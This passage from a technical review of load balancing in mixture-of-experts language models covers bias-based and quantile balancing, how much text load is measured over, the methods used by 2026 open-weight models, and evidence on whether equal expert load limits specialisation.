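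A step of 0.001 suits sigmoid scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Su warns that the step needs retuning for other kinds of score, and that some layers remain hard to balance with any constant step even when the scores are sigmoid.

### When every token favours the same experts

Hernanz trained two small language models with 32 experts per layer, four of them active, and used biases to balance the load across experts. He compared AdamW, a standard optimiser, with Muon, which many recent models use. Muon makes the updates to all experts about the same size, however many tokens they process. He expected this to weaken the feedback that makes busy experts busier. The correlation between an expert's load and the size of its updates did fall, from 0.38 to 0.02, but the first mixture-of-experts layer became harder to balance.

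The cause resembles the constant shift that Simon and colleagues found in SAEs. The router's average input pushes each expert's score in the same direction on every token. With Muon, the inputs to the first layer's router had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 for AdamW. The gap between the highest and lowest average expert scores reached 0.64 to 0.99. The difference between two biases can grow by at most 2u, or 0.002, per step, so a gap of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to cancel. Meanwhile, the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share on average, out of a maximum possible eight.

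Subtracting the average input removed this overload and changed the language model's loss by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps. Making the biases move four times as fast also removed most of the overload once the learning rate had warmed up. So a shift common to all inputs can make an expert lose tokens even if the usual feedback is weak. Centring helps here, as it does in SAEs.

### The target is still equal load

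The bias method removes the balancing loss but still pushes every expert towards the same firing frequency, k/N, because a bias stops drifting only when its expert's load is close to the average.

Su proposed Quantile Balancing, which also removes the step size. The router selects an expert for a token if the expert's biased score exceeds a cutoff τ, the (k+1)-th highest biased score on that token. For an expert with score s and bias b, this means b > τ − s. The method therefore computes τ − s for every token in the batch and sets b to exceed a fraction k/N of these values. If the cutoffs stayed the same, the router would then select the expert for exactly that fraction of tokens.

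Su derives this from an assignment problem that maximises the total score while requiring each expert to get the same number of tokens. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) had set up a similar problem, but with the equal share only as an upper limit. In Su's tests, the updates derived from that upper limit limited the load on busy experts but did not bring idle ones back into use.

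Expert Choice achieves exact balance by assigning each expert a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens, like Ayonrinde's Feature Choice with uniform quotas. This method has a serious flaw in a model that predicts the next token, because whether a token is assigned to an expert depends on later tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two of them active per token on average, the assignments could leak about 50 bits per token, which is more than enough to identify the next token. They avoid the problem by updating biases only after a batch, and Su does the same.

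### How much text has to be balanced

An equal-load target is stricter when trainers measure the load over less text. Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and a model has four experts. Experts A and B share the code equally, and C and D share the prose equally. Over the whole corpus, every load is 0.25, so the simplified loss NΣfᵢ² has its minimum value of 1. On a single code document, the loads are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the loss is 2. If trainers compute the loss for each document, it pushes the router to spread code over all four experts.

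Most training software does something close to this. It computes the loss separately on each device's micro-batch, which often contains only a few sequences, and then averages the results. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the loads across devices before computing the loss, which added less than 3% to training time under suitable settings. The table gives the average perplexity on held-out text, with the number of sequences used to measure the load in brackets.

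| Total parameters | Method | Narrow span | Wide span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 billion | Loss | 8.167 (4) | 8.038 (512) |
| 3.4 billion | Bias | 8.521 (4) | 8.080 (512) |
| 15 billion | Loss | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion | Loss | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128) |

The wider span helped in every case, and it helped the bias method most. Most of the gain came by 128 sequences.

The improvement comes from mixing different kinds of text, which lets the router treat them differently, and not from the more accurate measure of load that a larger sample gives. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the load from a random selection of tokens across the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity on the smallest model was 8.041, almost as low as with the full batch.

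A batch is only a sample of the corpus. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ϕ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, aim to balance expert use across the whole corpus. They minimise φ(p̄), where p̄ lists each expert's average router probability over all the training data. The function φ is strictly convex and symmetric across experts, so its minimum is at equal probabilities.

Averaging φ over batches would give the wrong answer. If φ is the sum of squares, for example, its average over batches equals its value for the corpus plus the variance of the probabilities between batches. Minimising it would therefore push every batch to look the same. Chen and colleagues instead keep a moving average m of the batch probabilities and use the loss

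αN Σ Pᵢφ′(m)ᵢ

where φ′(m)ᵢ is the slope of φ with respect to expert i's average. This slope replaces the load fᵢ in the traditional loss and works like a price that rises with long-run use. They recommend negative entropy for φ, which gives a price of log mᵢ + 1. As an expert's average use approaches zero, this price falls without limit, so the method favours nearly dead experts very strongly.

In pretraining runs of 10,000 steps, φ-balancing spread the load more evenly than the traditional loss, with similar or better validation loss. It targets equal use only because φ is symmetric. Chen and colleagues consider only symmetric functions, but Σpᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) would have its minimum at any chosen frequencies qᵢ, including long-tailed ones.

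Balancing expert load over many tokens can still leave the work unevenly spread across the hardware. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues trained models with 256 experts, six of them active, in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). With an exact version of Quantile Balancing, the busiest expert in the worst layer received 1.74 times its fair share over a whole batch but 6.4 times within a micro-batch. A single bias per expert can't adapt to each micro-batch. Adding a gradient based on the local load error reduced the micro-batch figure to 4.5 with little change in model quality, although they ran each setting only once.

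### What large models use in 2026

Hernanz compiled the balancing methods of recent open-weight models from their reports and published settings.

| Model | Balancing method |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Biases and a weak loss |
| GLM-5.3 | Biases and a loss |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Biases |
| Kimi K3 | Biases set by Quantile Balancing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Loss |

Biases are the most common choice, often combined with a small loss that limits imbalance over short spans. DeepSeek-V4 uses a bias step of 0.001 and a per-sequence loss with a weight of 0.0001. *Slicing and Dicing* reports that DeepSeek had earlier found biases insufficient on their own, and that models trained with both methods did better.

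Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Its developer, Kimi (2026), says that routing becomes a major challenge at this level of sparsity and that Quantile Balancing removes a sensitive setting. Neitemeier and colleagues explain that Kimi K3 estimates the batch-wide quantile this method needs by combining histograms from all devices, because no single device holds the whole batch.

In its first three layers, DeepSeek-V4 instead chooses experts with a fixed function of the token's identity, so those layers have no learned routing that could collapse. Their loads can't be exactly equal, though, because every occurrence of a given token goes to the same six experts. If one token makes up more than 1.6% of the text, each of its experts gets more than an equal share of the load.

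Balance can also break down after pretraining. During reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6, the busiest expert in one layer reached 16 times its fair share, and the developers froze the router.

Even experts that receive tokens can contribute very little. Hernanz describes a 60-billion-parameter model by Jin and colleagues, which used biases and AdamW. The experts in its lowest mixture-of-experts layers received too little gradient to offset weight decay, which steadily shrank their weights until disabling these experts barely changed the model's behaviour. With Muon, the weights didn't collapse, but disabling the experts still made little difference. Applying a text-prediction loss directly to the output of the first mixture-of-experts layer early in training kept that layer's experts useful.

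## Does equal load stop experts from specialising?

Equal firing frequencies are a poor target for SAE latents because each latent should represent one concept, and some concepts are far more common than others. An expert can handle many concepts, so a mixture-of-experts layer can still send every expert the same number of tokens. For example, one expert might handle part of a common concept while another handles hundreds of rare ones.

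### Packing concepts into experts

Suppose each token contains one of 10,000 concepts, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with s = 1, and a router sends each token to one of 64 experts. Under equal load, each expert receives 1/64 of tokens, or 1.6%. The rarest 5,000 concepts together make up 7% of tokens, so they would fill fewer than five experts, at about 1,100 concepts each. The router can also send rare concepts like these to any expert that has less than its equal share.

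The router has to split common concepts among several experts. The most common one occurs on 10% of tokens and needs at least seven experts, while a concept on 5% of tokens needs at least four. When k of N experts run on each token, equal load means each expert runs on k/N of tokens, so the limit depends on the model. The table gives the smallest number of experts that can cover a concept if every token containing it must go to at least one of them.

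| Experts per token | Equal share | Concept on 5% of tokens | Concept on 20% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 64 | 1.6% | 4 | 13 |
| 8 of 128 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 6.3% | 1 | 4 |
| 6 of 384 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 1.6% | 4 | 13 |
| 16 of 896 (Kimi K3) | 1.8% | 3 | 12 |

Splitting a concept across several experts does little harm if the concept has natural parts, such as the different programming languages in code, but it wastes parameters if those experts have to learn the same thing.

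Running several experts per token also loosens the constraint, because equal load fixes how often each expert runs but not which experts run together. Choosing 8 of 64 experts gives about 4.4 billion combinations, and the frequencies of these combinations can have a long tail even if all 64 experts run equally often.

However, experts that receive equal numbers of tokens can have very different amounts to learn. In the example, one expert learns about 1,100 rare concepts while another, with the same number of parameters, learns a seventh of one concept. If every concept needs about the same number of parameters, as Michaud and colleagues assume in their quantization model, the expert with the rare concepts runs out of parameters first. Giving each expert about 156 concepts would avoid this, but the expert with the most common concept would then process at least 6.5 times its equal share of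 tokens. Equal load could therefore leave rare concepts short of capacity without changing how often the model uses them.

### What the experts in a balanced model contain

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, provide the most direct evidence of packing. They trained SAEs with about a million latents on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so each latent's pre-activation is exactly the sum of a bias and one contribution from each expert. They kept the positive contributions and averaged them over 1.5 billion tokens. They say an expert "dominates" a latent if it supplies at least 20% of the total positive contribution.

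Between 85% and 93% of latents, depending on the layer, each had one or two dominant experts. In layer 30, the reported shares imply that an expert dominated about 9,200 latents on average, but one expert dominated only 224. The experts' sets of latents barely overlapped, and around 40% of expert pairs had no latent in common. A language model sorted the experts of layer 30 into eleven domains of very unequal size, with many experts for code, mathematics and text formatting. Within code, one expert specialised in Java and Android and another in front-end web pages.

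Packing predicts this, since several experts split each common domain by subfield. However, feature splitting makes the number of latents only a rough guide to the number of concepts. The study also covers only one model. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 measures load over the whole training batch, so the result shows that specialisation is possible under that form of balancing. Applying the same method to models that differ only in how they balance experts would show whether balancing makes experts harder to interpret.

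Even with equal load over a training batch, a model can also use its experts unevenly within one language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured the entropy of expert use on English and Hebrew text. With 128 experts, the maximum is 7 bits, and running the same eight experts on every token would give 3 bits. In most layers of the Qwen3 model, entropy was 5.0 to 5.5 bits, equivalent to spreading tokens evenly over 32 to 45 experts. Entropy was usually lower for Hebrew than for English, consistent with less common material fitting into fewer experts. A Nemotron model of similar size used its experts more evenly.

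Neurons inside experts show a similar concentration. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected neurons associated with particular domains and found that a minority of experts held most of each domain's neurons, while many held few or none. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary dense models, especially when routing is sparser. It describes experts as specialists in narrow linguistic and semantic tasks. These interpretability findings concern sparsity rather than load balancing.

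*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) is more sceptical. A router is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar activation vectors to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from the activations. In this study, different models' answers to the same question had about 60% overlap in experts, no more than answers to entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated inputs activated nearly the same experts.

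Part of the disagreement may come from counting how often experts are selected instead of measuring how much they contribute. In layer 30 of the Qwen3 model, the largest contributor to a latent supplied 51% of the positive total on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. The smallest of the eight contributors supplied 0.5%. The router could therefore select many of the same experts for two texts even if the texts depend on different ones.

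### Strength and span of balancing

Studies of load balancing measure how well a model predicts text, how differently it routes different kinds of text, or whether people can understand its experts. A gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on the others.

Without load balancing, most experts may never learn a specialty. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares language models trained with and without a balancing loss. Without the loss, the first mixture-of-experts layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later began to use a second, but the rest stayed almost idle. Within a few billion tokens of training, the model with the loss was better at predicting both training and held-out text.

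Muennighoff and colleagues still suspected that forcing roughly equal use limits specialisation. They thought some experts should be able to run more often than others, but the load-balancing loss penalises this. Their experiment can't test this suspicion because it compares only a loss weight of 0.01 with no loss, and a weaker loss or an unequal target might work better than either. Their final model used the loss and still had experts that specialised in particular domains and vocabulary, so balancing at this strength doesn't completely prevent specialisation.

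Qiu and colleagues did try weaker losses. The table shows the results for their smallest model.

| Sequences used to measure load | Weight of the loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.008 | 8.167 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 8.154 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 8.159 |
| 512 | 0.008 | 8.038 |

Weakening the balancing loss achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that came from measuring load over more text. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) similarly concludes that the amount of text over which load is measured matters more than the balancing method. Preventing dead experts requires much less balance than using the hardware efficiently, so trainers who treat these as one problem can suppress specialisation unnecessarily.

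In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, specialisation and prediction improved together. With the narrow span, no expert ran on more than 15% of code or mathematics tokens. With the wide span, many experts ran on over 20% of mathematics tokens. Different kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, which hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code. The 15-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 48% to 54%. However, the evidence for specialisation is mainly counts of how often each expert was selected, which don't show what the experts learned.

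Early routing patterns seem to persist. Switching from the narrow to the wide span after a tenth of training gave 54% of the improvement from using the wide span throughout, and switching halfway gave 33%. The wide span also made the largest model 5.8% slower to train, mostly because loads became uneven within micro-batches. Adding a very weak loss on each micro-batch reduced the slowdown to 2.6% but slightly increased perplexity.

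### When the true experts are known

In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) tested load balancing on data with a known structure. The inputs formed six clusters, each with its own linear rule for the output. They fitted 16 linear experts because a randomly initialised model with only six often misses a cluster. To balance the load, they added a penalty of λ times the KL divergence (a measure of difference) between average expert use and equal use.

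The measure of expert use was the effective number of experts, 1/Σρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the average router probability of expert i. A run succeeded if the fitted distribution was close enough to the true one. The table gives results over 20 random seeds.

| | Equal clusters | Skewed clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True effective number | 6.00 | 3.79 |
| Effective number, λ = 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| Success rate, λ = 0 | 100% | 85% |
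| Effective number, λ = 0.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Success rate, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 85% |
| Success rate, λ of 0.4 or more | 25–45% | 25–45% |

Mild balancing spread the work without reducing success, but strong balancing often prevented the model from finding the right solution within 10,000 updates. Without the balancing penalty, the surplus experts were correctly left nearly idle. Candocia and colleagues could then remove all but about six of the 16 experts with little loss of accuracy, whereas strongly balanced models needed nearly all of them.

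Balancing can hurt even when the clusters are equal in size, because it spreads the inputs over the 16 fitted experts instead of the six true ones. Each cluster contains 16.7% of inputs, which is 2.67 times an expert's equal share, so exactly equal use requires some expert to handle inputs from two clusters. A linear expert can't do this well because it represents only one linear rule. In this respect it is more like an SAE latent than an expert in a language model, and the packing argument doesn't apply to it.

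The skewed data don't test rare concepts either. One cluster had a frequency of one in a million, so the 10,000 training points almost never included it. The other five ranged from 7.4% to 38.9%, all above an equal share of 6.25%, so the experiment had no small clusters to pack together.

Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) also used equal groups in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*. They trained an image model on five equally common types of drawing, with a penalty for uneven expert use. The model worked best with about seven experts, some of which combined drawings from different types, and it reconstructed images better than a model with one expert per type. Nikolic and colleagues conclude that the experts found more useful categories than the human labels. But if seven experts are equally busy, each gets 14.3% of the images, while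 each type makes up 20%, so some experts must mix types.

### Rarely used experts in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on a narrower task, where expert use can be very uneven. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) ranked the experts in two models by how often each ran on sample data. They then removed the least used experts without retraining and measured the models' average scores on seven mathematics tests.

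| Model | All experts | Top three quarters | Top half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.9 | 64.5 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 79.7 | 69.4 | 60.4 |

Running three experts per token instead of four, with all experts available, lowered the first model's score only to 76.0. He and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts hold indispensable knowledge. The damage may instead arise because removing experts sends tokens to others that never learned to process them, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Removing a random quarter of the experts would help show how much of the damage comes from this. An expert that rarely runs on mathematics may also run often on other text, so these experts are not necessarily rarely used across the whole corpus.

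Their fine-tuning method, ExpertCondenser, makes expert use even less equal by dropping the balancing loss and lowering the routing biases of experts that are less useful for the task. Two experts per layer run on every token, with weights that still depend on the token. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning on a mathematics data set.

| Fine-tuning method | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE |
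| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with balancing loss | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| No balancing loss | 70.4 | 59.0 |
| No balancing loss, with biases | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| No balancing loss, with biases and always-active experts | 73.1 | 63.4 |
| Balancing loss and always-active experts | 71.0 | 60.9 |

Fine-tuning without the balancing loss gave better results with or without always-active experts. This fits the earlier finding about span, since a balancing loss applied to mathematics alone spreads one kind of text across every expert. The result doesn't show that pretraining would work without balancing.

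He and colleagues also argue that the always-active experts absorb knowledge from rarely used ones. When they treated the always-active experts as ordinary ones after training, accuracy fell. This shows that the model depends on the always-active experts, but not that their knowledge came from the rarely used ones.

### Giving more weight to experts with high losses

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that equal traffic doesn't make experts equally good. Their method multiplies each token's prediction loss by each selected expert's router weight and the length of that expert's output vector. It keeps a running average of this product for each expert and gives experts with higher averages more weight in training.

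In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven tasks from 66.3% to 67.7%. Balancing with biases alone gave 64.3%. In a smaller model, the mutual information between experts and domains (how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text) rose by 12.9%. The average loss per expert hardly changed, so specialisation can increase without prediction improving to match. The new method also worked better with the usual balancing loss than without it (55.2% compared with 54.5%).

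The gains probably do not come from helping weak experts. The new weights are softmax(μ + ηℓ), where μ is the vector of old weights, ℓ is the vector of average losses, and η is 0.001 in the best small model. If two experts' losses differ by 0.58, the reported gap between the best and worst, their weights would differ by only about 0.06%. Output lengths could increase the differences in ℓ, but those differences would have to be over 100 times larger to change the weights by 10%.

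The gains may instead come from emphasising tokens on which experts produce large outputs. When Teng and colleagues left out the output length, the average score across five tasks fell from 62.6% to 61.4%, close to the 61.0% achieved with standard training.

The method also seems unlikely to favour rarely used experts. It averages over all tokens in the batch, so an expert that runs half as often as another with the same loss per token gets an average about half as large. Teng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on training data with very uneven domains.
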